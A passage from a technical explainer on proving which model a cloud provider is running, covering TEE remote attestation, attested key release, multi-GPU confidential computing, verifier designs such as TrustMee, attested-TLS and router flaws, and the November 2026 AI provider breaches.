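|---|---|
| Challenge | Send evidence that it recorded last week |
| Boot measurements | Run serving software that reports a false digest |
| GPU report | Use an ordinary GPU, whose memory Cloud B can read and alter |
| Weights' digest | Load a different model |
| Connection key | Pass on evidence from another, honest machine |
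| Certificates | Sign invented evidence with a key of its own |

Instead of using the free field, the software can add the weights' digest to one of the boot registers or rely on the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of Linux that hashes files as programs open them. IMA writes each file's path and digest to a log and adds every entry to a protected register, so a verifier can detect changes to the log. The verifier can then apply rules to the entries. Imamura suggests rejecting library versions with known flaws, and the same rule could reject any machine whose log contains the malicious LiteLLM release. Tinfoil's disk images use a fourth method, in which the boot measurement covers settings that include the image's expected root.

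A log works better than a single digest for the cardiology adapter because a server may load and unload adapters all day. If the software hashed only the main weights at start-up, the hospital's evidence would not cover an adapter loaded an hour later.

Even complete evidence of this kind describes only the machine, not the individual answers it produces. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) adds a separate signed statement for each answer. The server hashes the weights once at start-up and includes that digest in every statement, along with commitments to the input, the system prompt and the output. Months later, the hospital could use the statement to show an auditor which model produced a particular paragraph.

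### Where the reference values come from

A verifier can calculate the reference values for an open-source program with a reproducible build by compiling it, and for a publicly available container image by hashing it. If the serving software is proprietary, the customer has to accept the developer's list of digests and learns only that the machine is running software whose digest is on it.

Imamura proposes a way to check a secret program without revealing it. The developer compiles the source code inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the source code's digest to the compiled program's measurement. A second TEE runs agreed tests on the same source code and signs the results. The verifier checks that both signed statements contain the same source digest, and that the program's measurement matches the one in the evidence from the running machine. The compiler and testing tools must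 be public, because otherwise the customer would have to trust them without being able to inspect them.

The small prototype runs Bandit, which looks for common security mistakes in Python code, inside SGX, an older Intel TEE. A developer can also run many tests and show only the ones that went well, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tests they require. The method would extend to weights, which the second TEE could test without a build step.

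### PAL\*M: evidence for what a machine did

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) applies attestation to whole operations on a model. Its software runs in a TDX virtual machine with an H100. It hashes an operation's inputs as they enter protected memory, carries out the operation, and hashes the outputs. It then puts the operation's name, a challenge and all the digests into the free field, and the hardware signs the result. Anyone with the signed evidence can check it later without contacting the machine.

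The operations cover most of a model's life:

- preparing a data set, computing statistics about it, and linking two kinds of digest of the same data
- training, fine-tuning and quantisation
- testing a model on a benchmark
- answering one prompt, or a series of prompts in a chat session

For quantisation, the evidence contains digests of the original model, tokenizer, settings, method and finished model. The medical firm could attach this evidence to its record for the 8-bit model, so the clouds would no longer have to rely on the firm's claim about which weights it started from. For a chat session, the evidence covers the model, the tokenizer, the latest prompt and response, and the full chat history. There is no separate entry for an adapter at this stage, so the firm would have to hash its cardiology adapter as part of the model.

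The combined evidence can trace a model from fine-tuning to an answer. Atlas, Intel's provenance framework, has a similar aim but leaves the GPU outside its protected zone. PAL\*M includes the GPU and uses multiset hashing for training data read from disk in random order.

Chantasantitam and colleagues put the overhead at under 11% for common operations. They calculate it as a share of the total running time, which gives a smaller percentage than the increase over the original time. The original time also comes from a machine already running TDX, so the figure excludes the overhead of confidential computing itself. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of about 15 GB, along with the increase over the original time, calculated from their timings.

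| Operation | Without evidence | With evidence | Reported overhead | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Quantisation | 774 s | 813 s | 4.8% | 5.1% |
| Benchmark test (MMLU), data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 s | 256 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| One prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |

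Three of these exceed 11% even by the paper's own measure, although the paper describes evidence for a single prompt as an uncommon case. Some work on data sets also has high overhead. Preparing a sample of BookCorpus, a collection of novels, took 60% longer when the software read the data from disk and hashed each record.

Producing evidence for a single prompt tripled the running time, mostly because the prototype spent 27 seconds hashing. Hashing took 28 seconds in the 50-prompt session, so nearly all of that time must have gone on the weights rather than the conversation. The prototype hashed about 0.55 GB per second, and at that rate the firm's 70 GB would take over two minutes. Hashing the weights once at start-up would remove nearly all of this delay from later requests. Obtaining the signed reports from the processor and the GPU took between 0.7 and 1.6 seconds in the tests on models,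 which is tolerable at the start of a session but would be noticeable if repeated for every question.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches all possible runs of a protocol for one that violates a stated goal. They assumed an attacker who controls the network, the disk and the host machine. Tamarin proved, among other things, that the signing keys stay secret, that any accepted evidence came from the genuine quoting enclave, and that the reported output belongs to the stated operation and inputs. The proofs cover four versions of the protocol, with data in memory or on disk and with public or private outputs.

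The proof covers the messages and assumes that hashes and signatures are unbreakable and that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works correctly. It treats the GPU and the virtual machine as a single unit with a secure link, so it doesn't cover an attacker who reassigns the GPU. It represents each operation as an abstract function, so it wouldn't reveal a bug in the real quantisation code. One property of the multiset hash was proved by hand. Side channels and physical attacks are out of scope.

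A dishonest provider could also run the same prompt several times and present only the answer it liked, with valid evidence. The paper suggests using challenges that expire or accepting evidence only for whole sessions, whose history a verifier can see.

### Releasing keys only to attested machines

A customer can forget to check evidence or ignore a failed check. With key release, a server that fails the check can't use the model's weights. The model's owner encrypts the weights before distributing them, and a service called a key broker releases the decryption key only to a machine whose evidence passes.

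In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for proving which model a machine is running. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, describes the design. The manifest identifies the weights and lists measurements of the serving software allowed to unlock them. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key broker, sign the manifest. It can also link to an OpenSSF signature, so that the file has provenance as well as a release policy.

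When Cloud B's server starts, it requests a single-use challenge from the broker. The server returns evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the policy requires it, together with a new public key. The broker checks the certificates, the measurements, the freshness of the evidence and whether anyone has revoked the approval. It then encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Somebody who forwards another machine's evidence therefore receives a key they can't decrypt.

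The broker's trusted manifest must be set in advance. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive policy, sign it with invented keys and send it with a request. The approval also expires, and a server that doesn't renew it on time must stop answering and wipe the key from memory, though Siddique notes that changing state in Python code doesn't guarantee that the key is gone.

OPAQUE's public demonstration tests much less than this. It sends the broker one request with an approved software measurement and one with a changed measurement, and the broker releases a key only for the approved one. But the evidence is synthetic and the key is a placeholder. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, found that the broker and the server run in one ordinary Python process. The demonstration's suite of 91 tests uses invented certificate authorities and skips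 the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud, but the public tests can't confirm that.

The format mainly protects the model's owner from whoever runs the hardware, though an approved program could still leak the weights if it contained a function for exporting them. The hospital needs to know which model answered, and the release of the key doesn't establish that, because a server that has received the right key might also hold other, unencrypted models. Either the approved software would have to refuse every model except the one in the manifest, or the hospital would still need the weights' digest in its evidence.

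### Models that need several GPUs

The firm's 70 GB model fits on one H100, but many models have to be split across several GPUs. These GPUs exchange intermediate results for every token, usually over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, and the system has to encrypt that traffic as well. Each GPU must supply its own signed report, and the verifier has to confirm that all the GPUs belong to the same virtual machine. If one of eight were an ordinary GPU, Cloud B could alter the part of the model stored there.

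GPU confidential computing can now protect workloads that run on several GPUs in a single server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models on eight B200s, from the generation after the H100, with an Intel TDX virtual machine and encrypted NVLink. Much of the literature treats multi-GPU confidential computing as impossible with current hardware. As late as April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, citing an earlier report, that it was not yet supported.

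Asad and Grunseid's best configurations were only slightly slower than the same server without protection. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13%. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, measured speed on one server and did not test its security. They also left out the time for attestation and for starting the virtual machine.

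Most of the slowdown has two causes. The first is that every command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. In one test, vLLM issued about 185 commands for each generation step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step of 4.5 milliseconds. Software that bundles the commands avoids most of this delay, but unsuitable settings led to losses of 30% to 40%. The second cause is the encryption of NVLink traffic, which reduces bandwidth by 10% to 18%. The effect is greatest when the model reads a long prompt and writes little. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the eight-GPU loss was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048, so a short reply about a drug dose would be nearer the 14% loss.

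Encryption also slows the loading of weights. Asad and Grunseid measured transfer speeds of 3.5 to 10 GB per second from the processor to one GPU, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. The firm's model would take 7 to 20 seconds to transfer instead of 1.4. Five processor cores could hash the model at least as fast as the encrypted transfer, so computing a digest during the transfer adds little time.

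Protection across eight GPUs in one server is established and measured, but protection across a whole rack is a product feature that still lacks published results. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in one rack, and NVIDIA says that its Vera processor supports confidential computing and the older Grace does not. In June 2026, two of the company's engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), announced a conference talk on attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and NVLink switches as one trusted system. They listed binding separate components together, to prevent relay and substitution, among the challenges they had met. Neither source reports a customer's model running in a confidential rack. A model spread over several servers raises a further problem, because Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted traffic between servers.

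### What customers can check today

Most customers of large AI companies can't check which model is answering them. *Beyond Training*, Ansari's September 2026 survey, examined the documentation of four major services as it stood on 22 May. It found no documented confidential inference at Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Amazon both sell TEEs to customers who want to run their own software, but neither offered attested answers through its model service (Vertex AI and Bedrock, respectively). None of the four issued a certificate linking an answer to the weights that produced it. The survey attributes the lack of attested inference to product decisions, since the technology is already on sale.

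Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering an encrypted version of its Model Vault on 16 September. Model Vault gives each customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models, and the encrypted version runs on Intel or AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere charges nothing extra for it, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere's director of serving inference said that "every inference returns an attestation report" covering the hardware, software and security policies.

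Kerner could not establish whether the system verifies the machine for each request or only when it boots. A report attached to every answer would be of limited use if it repeated a check from three weeks earlier. The company's description also doesn't mention the weights. If their digest is missing, a customer has strong evidence about the serving software but none about the model. Even with a digest, there would be no public file to compare it with, because Cohere would supply both the model and the reference value. A customer could still record the digest and use it to detect an unannounced change of model.

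Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so auditors can connect the measurements to readable code. It registers the reference values with Intel's Trust Authority, a verification service. Customers can also check the environment themselves with open-source tools.

Instead of waiting for its providers, the medical firm would do better to rent confidential virtual machines with GPUs, install its own serving software and include the weights' digest in the evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues name Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure as suppliers of suitable machines. The firm would have to maintain the list of reference values itself and update it with every new version of vLLM or the Linux kernel.

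### What the customer still has to trust

Attestation depends first on trusting the chip makers. Intel and NVIDIA certify the keys that sign the evidence, so either could in principle certify a key for a machine that doesn't exist. They also run some of the services that check the evidence. In the PAL\*M prototype, NVIDIA's service verified the reports from NVIDIA's GPU. An independent verifier can repeat the signature checks, but it can't check whether the chip's design is sound.

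Firmware is another source of risk, because everything else relies on the isolation it enforces. A verifier should check the firmware versions in the evidence against an up-to-date list and reject any with known flaws. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the freshness of the reference values among the factors that determine how strong the evidence is. If the hospital's list is six months old, a machine whose firmware has a flaw discovered since then will pass.

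The measurements also describe software only as it starts. If an attacker exploits a bug in vLLM on the second day and takes control of the running program, the boot registers don't change, and the hospital's next challenge still returns correct-looking evidence. IMA would record a new program file if the attacker ran one, but it might not record an attack that stays in memory.

Researchers with physical access to such hardware have defeated its protections. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that TEEs are designed to resist software attacks, so a customer has to judge a machine's physical surroundings separately. Anyone who extracts a signing key can make signatures that look genuine until the manufacturer finds out and revokes the key. In the hospital's case, Cloud B owns the building. Attestation can detect a changed model or program there, but the hospital still depends on Cloud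 B to control who can touch the machines.

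## Verifying evidence from several clouds

The router may send one of the hospital's questions to Cloud A and the next to Cloud B. Each cloud returns its own evidence, and the hospital's software must check that both machines are running the medical firm's signed model on acceptable hardware. A verifier built for Cloud B's evidence may not be able to read Cloud A's, even if both clouds use the same processors.

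### Why the same chip produces different evidence

Cloud B gives its virtual machine direct access to Intel's TDX, so the hospital receives Intel's signed evidence, called a quote, with the boot measurements and free field described earlier. Suppose Cloud A has the same chip but follows Microsoft Azure's design, which adds a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM). A TPM is a small security chip that stores and signs measurements, and a vTPM does the same job in software. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting evidence as a TPM quote, a set of TPM registers and an event log, in addition to the hardware's own report.

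Verifying Cloud A's evidence therefore takes an extra step. The verifier checks Intel's signature, confirms that the hardware report covers the virtual TPM's key, and then checks what the TPM signed with that key. AMD's TEE for virtual machines, SEV-SNP, uses another report format. Its report has one measurement from launch and no register that software can extend later, so a cloud that wants to record later boot stages needs another method, such as a virtual TPM.

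| What the verifier needs | Intel TDX, direct | AMD SEV-SNP, direct | Either chip behind Azure's vTPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial memory | Digest in the quote | Launch measurement in the report | In the hardware report underneath |
| Later boot stages | Four registers | No registers | TPM registers and event log |
| The hospital's challenge | 64-byte free field | 64-byte free field | Normally in the TPM's quote |
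| Signatures to check | Intel's | AMD's | The chip maker's, then the vTPM's |

Trustee, an open-source verifier, treats these combinations as four separate platforms. The GPU adds another format because NVIDIA's reports use the SPDM protocol, which neither processor's evidence uses. Each cloud may also start virtual machines with its own firmware, so one disk image can produce a different initial measurement in each cloud, and the firm has to keep a list of reference values for both.

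### The IETF's roles and tokens

The IETF's remote attestation architecture, RATS, standardises the roles of verifier and relying party (here the hospital), among others. The attester is the machine that produces evidence. An endorser, usually the chip maker, supplies the certificates, and a reference value provider supplies the expected digests. The verifier and the relying party each have an owner who sets their policy, and the two policies can differ. For example, the verifier's might accept any firmware without known flaws, while the hospital's might also require a server in its own country.

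A result can reach the hospital in two ways. In the "passport" arrangement, Cloud B sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result, and shows it to each customer. In the "background check" arrangement, the hospital receives the evidence itself and passes it to a verifier of its choice. The passport saves work when thousands of customers use one machine. The background check suits a hospital that wants its own challenge in the evidence and wants to choose the verifier itself rather than leave that to Cloud B.

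The IETF has also standardised a format, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), for claims about a device or program. A verifier can issue its findings as an EAT Attestation Result (EAR), which adds ratings on a common scale. For the hospital, the contents might look roughly like this (a schematic version with invented values):

```
verifier          medical firm, key 4e19...
hardware          acceptable: Intel TDX, NVIDIA H100
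software          acceptable: serving image 5b7d...
weights           31ac...
connection key    8f20...
challenge         c07e...
expires           14:05 UTC
```

The ratings for Cloud A and Cloud B would look alike, which makes the hospital's software much simpler. The hospital should still require the digest of the model's weights as a separate claim, because a software rating doesn't cover the model.

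These standards apply mostly after the difficult part, which is parsing and validating each vendor's native evidence. The main server TEEs don't produce EATs. Intel's quotes and AMD's reports are still binary structures with their own layouts, and a verifier has to process them before it can write a token. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues note that efforts to standardise TDX results and AMD reference values are still drafts, and that they also leave the native evidence unchanged. Another IETF format, the Conceptual Messages Wrapper, packages evidence, certificates and reference values together without interpreting them.

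Ott and colleagues have proposed a universal report that a verifier could check without platform-specific code. The reference values would arrive as metadata signed by recognised authorities. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues object that this moves the maintenance from one verifier to many attesters, each of which would have to keep complete, current values for everything it runs. The hospital would still have to decide which authorities to trust.

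### Three places to put the verifier

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each offer an attestation service for their own platform. These services are easy to adopt, but the hospital wants to know whether Cloud B is cheating, and a result signed by Cloud B is weak evidence of that. The result is more useful against an outsider who has broken into one server but not into the attestation service. Google's Confidential Space, whose verifier is proprietary, also checks the signatures on a container image and reports who signed it, so a customer can accept every image the firm signs without updating a digest after each release.

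An independent service can check the evidence instead of the cloud provider. Intel Trust Authority can verify an Intel TDX machine and its NVIDIA GPUs together, in several clouds or on a customer's own premises. The hospital already has to trust Intel as the maker of the TDX chips. Using Intel's service increases that dependence, because Intel also decides how soon to reject its own older firmware.

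*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) shows how the work can be divided in an extreme case. The platform it describes, Targon, rents out GPU machines that belong to anonymous owners. Targon sends each owner an encrypted disk image, calculates the expected boot measurements in advance, and stores them with the disk's key in a key broker. When the machine starts, a small agent sends a quote to the broker, which passes it to Intel Trust Authority. Intel confirms that the quote is genuine, but the broker checks the measurements against the expected ones and releases the key if they match. Customers therefore still depend on Manifold Labs, which runs Targon, to judge whether the right software is running. The paper comes from Manifold Labs and Intel, so neither company is a disinterested judge of the design.

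The third choice is to self-host the verifier with Trustee or Veraison, a similar open-source framework. This removes the cloud and any outside service from the decision, but somebody has to maintain the software.

| Who runs the verifier | Examples | Whom the hospital trusts, besides the chip makers | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud | Services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft | The cloud it is trying to check | A separate integration for each cloud |
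| An independent company | Intel Trust Authority | The service's operator | Policy and reference values |
| The customer | Trustee, Veraison | Its own staff and the open-source code | Policy, reference values, and updates for every format |

If the medical firm runs Trustee on the hospital's behalf, the hospital has to trust the firm's verifier. That may be reasonable, since the firm already chooses and signs the model. A more cautious hospital could send the same evidence to a second verifier that somebody else runs.

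A self-run verifier can also be attacked through the drivers that parse evidence. Trustee ships 11 of these drivers, one for each kind of evidence, and runs them as ordinary code inside the verifier's process. They parse data that an attacker may have written, and they use large libraries such as OpenSSL, in which researchers have found flaws that let an attacker run code remotely. A bug in a driver for an obscure chip could therefore let someone forge results for Intel and AMD machines too. Veraison runs its drivers as separate processes, which contains the damage better. With either design, operators have a reason to refuse support for unusual platforms.

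### TrustMee: verification code that travels with the evidence

TrustMee, an extension to Trustee, removes the platform-specific code from the verifier. The attester sends its evidence with either a small program that can read it or a reference to that program. The program is in WebAssembly, a portable code format, and runs in a sandbox where it can use only what the verifier gives it.

Letting Cloud B supply the program that judges Cloud B's evidence sounds absurd, because Cloud B could send one that approves everything. TrustMee deals with this by treating the program as one more artifact to measure:

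1. The verifier finds the program in its cache, in the request or in a public registry, and hashes it.
2. It looks up the program's signer and sets limits. A program from an unknown signer may still run, but with a small computing budget and no network access.
3. The program parses the evidence, checks the signatures and certificates, and returns a list of claims.
4. The verifier adds the program's digest and its signer's key to the list, and compares everything with the policy and reference values.
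5. The verifier signs the result as an EAR.

A program that approved everything would have the wrong digest or signer and fail at step 4. This check works only if the verifier picks the policy without relying on what the program returns. Otherwise a malicious program could choose which policy the verifier applies by labeling its evidence "TDX".

The policy can name either one exact program, by its digest, or a signer such as Intel. Naming the signer allows updates without changing the policy, but an attacker could send an old version with a known flaw for as long as its signature stays valid. TrustMee's signatures expire for this reason, and the operator can also check whether the signer has revoked one. Naming the digest prevents this attack but requires changing the policy with every update.

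TrustMee isolates a faulty program but does not correct its results. If an authorised program for AMD evidence fails to detect a forged certificate, the verifier will sign a false result for AMD machines, though results for Intel machines will be unaffected. This isolation also depends on the sandbox being secure, and the compiler it uses has had two known bugs on x86 processors that could have allowed a program to escape.

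Sadri Sinaki and colleagues measured verification time on one server with an Intel Xeon processor, with 50 runs per setting. They compiled the programs and loaded them into memory beforehand, and excluded network delays.

| Evidence | Native code used for comparison | TrustMee's time |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | Trustee's driver | 3.67 times as long |
| AMD SEV-SNP, with the verifier doing the cryptography | Trustee's driver | 1.47 times as long |
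| Intel TDX | Trustee's driver, with Intel's library | 3.3% faster |
| Intel TDX | Driver with the same Rust library as TrustMee | 3.17 times as long |
| Intel SGX | Trustee's driver, with Intel's library | 6.7% faster |
| Intel SGX | Driver with the same Rust library as TrustMee | 2.7 times as long |

TrustMee ran faster than the shipped Intel drivers because it replaces Intel's own library, which was hard to convert to WebAssembly, with a faster one written in Rust. When both used the same library, the sandboxed version took about three times as long.

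The differences are small in absolute terms. When the verifier did the cryptography for AMD evidence, the extra time fell below 3 milliseconds. This implies that a native check takes less than about 6.4 milliseconds, and that even the version that took 3.67 times as long added less than about 17 milliseconds. Obtaining the signed reports takes far longer, as the PAL\*M tests showed. The verifier must also compile any program it has never seen, which took 514 milliseconds for AMD and 272 for TDX, and sending the program with the evidence adds 3 to 4 MB. An operator who knows which clouds it will use can send and compile the programs in advance.

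The design lets one program build on another. In one demonstration, a program checks the TDX or AMD evidence and then reads a policy that the measurements cover, which lists the container images and commands that the machine will accept. Trustee currently reports only that policy's digest. In another demonstration, a program replays a record of the jumps that running software made and looks for any that the software's code doesn't allow. This could eventually help with attacks that take over a server after boot, but in the prototype no hardware signs the record.

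None of the five demonstrations covers an NVIDIA GPU, so the medical firm couldn't yet use TrustMee to verify the machines that run its model. It also has little need to, because its clouds use common processors for which native drivers exist. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues suggest keeping native drivers for the most common TEEs and using TrustMee for the rest. TrustMee helps most with a new chip, or with evidence about software that only one vendor understands.

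### Workloads that move

Kubernetes runs the firm's model in pods, which are groups of containers, and when demand changes or hardware fails, it stops a pod on one machine and starts a replacement on another. Customers therefore want a workload identity, a name such as "cardiology service, medical firm" that stays the same wherever the program runs. Under SPIFFE, an open standard for such names, each program gets a short-lived certificate, and organisations can agree to accept each other's certificates across clouds.

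A certificate of this kind shows only what the issuer checked before granting it, which may be just the account that started the pod. To make the certificate useful for provenance, the issuer should first require a verifier to approve the evidence, and should tie the certificate to a key that exists only inside the attested machine. The hospital could then check one kind of certificate for both clouds, but it would have to trust the issuer.

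*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how evidence can identify a pod. The usual open-source system, Confidential Containers, gives each pod its own virtual machine. Each virtual machine takes about 2 GB of memory, so a server with 64 GB can hold roughly 30 pods. The paper's system, dstack-capsule, lets several pods share one protected virtual machine, so it needs a way to tell them apart.

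The boot registers are a poor place for this, because software can only add to them. After a week of pods starting and stopping, a verifier would need the whole history to make sense of the final value. dstack-capsule measures its own software into a register during setup and then freezes it. Each pod's identity goes into the free field instead:

$$F_{\text{pod}} = H(u,\ \text{pod ID},\ H(\text{specification}),\ \text{workload ID})$$

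Here $u$ is data from the pod, which can include the hospital's challenge and a connection key. The specification lists the container images, settings and commands. A trusted agent on the machine fills in the other values and uses the operating system to identify the calling pod, so one pod can't pose as another.

If the firm's pod moves, its workload ID and specification stay the same, but the pod ID and the machine change, so the hospital needs new evidence. The storage keys are also tied to one machine, so the new pod can't open the old pod's encrypted disk. It has to obtain and check the weights and the cardiology adapter again. The specification doesn't automatically cover those files, so the firm should add their expected digests to it. The firm should also name container images by digest, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image.

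Yang and colleagues, who work for OPPO and Phala, argue that Confidential Containers can prove only that a trusted operating system is running. TrustMee's demonstration weakens that argument because it used Confidential Containers and recovered the list of permitted images from a policy tied to the hardware's measurements. dstack-capsule has a clearer advantage in memory use, but it supports only Intel TDX, so it wouldn't give the firm one method for both chips.

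Targon takes the opposite approach and ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first passed attestation. This makes it harder for an owner to copy the disk to another machine, but if the address changes, the virtual machine becomes permanently inaccessible. An address is also a weak identity for hardware, because several machines in one building can share it. Targon repeats the attestation with a fresh challenge about every 72 minutes and puts the GPU's report inside the processor's signed quote so that the two can't come from different machines.

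### A valid connection to the wrong machine

Attested TLS combines remote attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, by including the connection's key in the evidence. In 2026, Sardar and colleagues found that an attacker can still divert such a connection to another machine. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

An ordinary TLS certificate identifies whose server the customer has reached. The other half of the protocol, attestation evidence, identifies the server's software and type of chip, which thousands of machines may share. If the customer's software relies on the evidence without checking the server's name, it will accept any matching machine, including one in a building that the attacker controls.

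A diverted connection can do harm because machines with matching measurements may not be equally safe. Attackers with physical access have defeated TEEs before, and one compromised machine could receive traffic meant for all the secure ones. Using several clouds increases this risk, since the hospital accepts a longer list of measurements from more places. The hospital might also be legally required to keep patient data in one country, and matching measurements don't show where a machine is.

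In general, the repair is to have the customer's software check the server's ordinary identity as well as the evidence, and reject the connection unless both belong to the same machine. The evidence should also depend on the particular TLS session, because otherwise an attacker could use a copied key in another session. These measures stop an outsider from redirecting traffic, but they can't stop Cloud B from sending the hospital to a compromised machine of its own, because Cloud B legitimately holds the certificate for its name.

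### Evidence through a router

With an ordinary router, the hospital's encrypted connection ends at the router, which reads the question, picks a cloud and opens a second connection. The router may check Cloud B's evidence carefully, but the hospital can't verify that it did. Running the router in a TEE would be useful because the hospital could then verify which routing software it uses, but that evidence still wouldn't identify the model that answered.

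The hospital needs evidence from the machine that computes the answer, and a router can pass it along without being able to forge it:

1. The hospital sends a challenge, and the router forwards it to a cloud, say Cloud B.
2. Cloud B's machine returns evidence that contains the challenge and its own public key.
3. The hospital's verifier checks the evidence, and the hospital encrypts the question so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
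4. The router forwards the encrypted question and returns the answer, which the machine has encrypted and signed.

The router can still see the size and timing of each message and bill for the message. It can no longer choose a model by reading the question. If Cloud B fails in the middle of a session, the hospital has to check Cloud A's evidence before sending anything more.

This protection fails if any important value travels outside the encryption. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a case at Venice, a service that resells models running in other companies' TEEs. The customer's software encrypts the prompt to the protected machine, but the key for encrypting the answer travels in an ordinary header, which Venice's server rewrites on every request. Somebody inside Venice or an intruder on its servers could insert a different key and read the answers.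 A router in that position could also change an answer before passing it on, unless the protected machine had signed it. Miller does not report any attacker using this flaw. A researcher called KTibow reported the flaw in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including Miller's, had missed it.

Even when evidence comes from the right machine, a passing check may prove less than it appears to. An audit of six TEE-based systems for running models, summarised in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026), found nine recurring types of failure. Some checks passed even though the model didn't match. Other checks ignored the settings for generating text, or lacked evidence that the processor and GPU had worked on the same request.

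Longer chains are even harder to verify. According to *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, the documentation of the routing service Tangle, the operators it uses report for themselves which provider is behind them, and Tangle can't verify these reports. It therefore excludes these operators when a customer asks for zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request.

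### The provider incidents of November 2026

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported on 19 November that the security company Dragos had found three breaches at AI providers by hiding traps in about two million prompts. The prompts contained unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Any use of a link or key showed that somebody had read the prompt containing it. Dragos ran the test from July to November. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October and began trying some of the keys within hours. None of the three providers knew they had been breached until Dragos told them.

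Other prompts leaked without a break-in. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Dragos studied a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest reseller. Dragos found that sellers could turn on logging and keep the prompts. The sellers it traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the links in more than half of the prompts, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says Dragos identified MiniMax as the source of an exposure. MiniMax said its security system had extracted links from forwarded requests and opened some of them, and that it had found no other sign of disclosure to third parties in the requests it checked.

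OpenRouter, a large routing service, responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the entry points that providers offer for particular models. Some withdrawals were precautionary, and the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. OpenRouter didn't name the three providers, but Miller reports that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. They may not be the three that Dragos found breached. OpenRouter also links to a notice from another provider, Together, about prompts that leaked in June and July.

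These findings are strong evidence that prompts reached people who shouldn't have had them, but much weaker evidence of misrouting. A triggered trap shows that someone read the prompt but doesn't identify the model that answered it, and a breached provider may still have run the model the customer ordered. The MiniMax case shows that requests sent to one company can continue to another, but a reseller of MiniMax's models would have to forward them somewhere, and the customer may well have received the right model. The marketplace is more worrying because a buyer there has little idea whose machine will answer, although Dragos's results don't show that the sellers substituted cheaper models. An untouched trap doesn't prove that a route was secure, since a careful thief may copy a prompt without trying the key.

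OpenRouter wrote that it was still examining network paths for requests that providers might be forwarding to third parties, and that it was adapting Dragos's method for regular use. Customers can limit requests to endpoints with a zero-retention policy, but OpenRouter notes that this setting doesn't cover plugins and tools such as web search. The setting selects providers by their stated policy and doesn't give the customer evidence from the machine that handles the request.

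A TEE doesn't help if the provider bypasses it. Phala serves models only from TEEs, but Miller found that its breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. He also found that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day. Customers who reach a provider through a router and never check the evidence can't detect such a bypass.

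At another provider, NEAR AI, the attacker got inside the protected software between 6 and 8 November. The attacker used a flaw in NEAR's proxy to reach an administrative function of SGLang, the program that served the models, and ran malicious code. NEAR had set no password on SGLang's administrative routes, one of which replaces the model's weights. A company called teemoon had reviewed dozens of NEAR's software images since July and had warned in August that these functions could be used without a password, but its reviewers missed the flaw in the proxy. Attestation had made their review possible by identifying the software that NEAR was running, but a customer who compared the measurements with the published values would have found that they matched.

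## Checking a model's identity from its outputs

Many providers supply no hardware evidence, so their customers can't use remote attestation. If Cloud B is one of these providers, the medical firm can still check its answers. The firm holds the 8-bit weights and can run them on its own machines to see what a genuine copy produces. Cloud B may supply only the text, or it may add the random seed behind each answer, a short record of the model's internal numbers, or a mathematical proof of the whole computation. What the firm can learn depends on which of these it receives.

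### Comparing samples of answers

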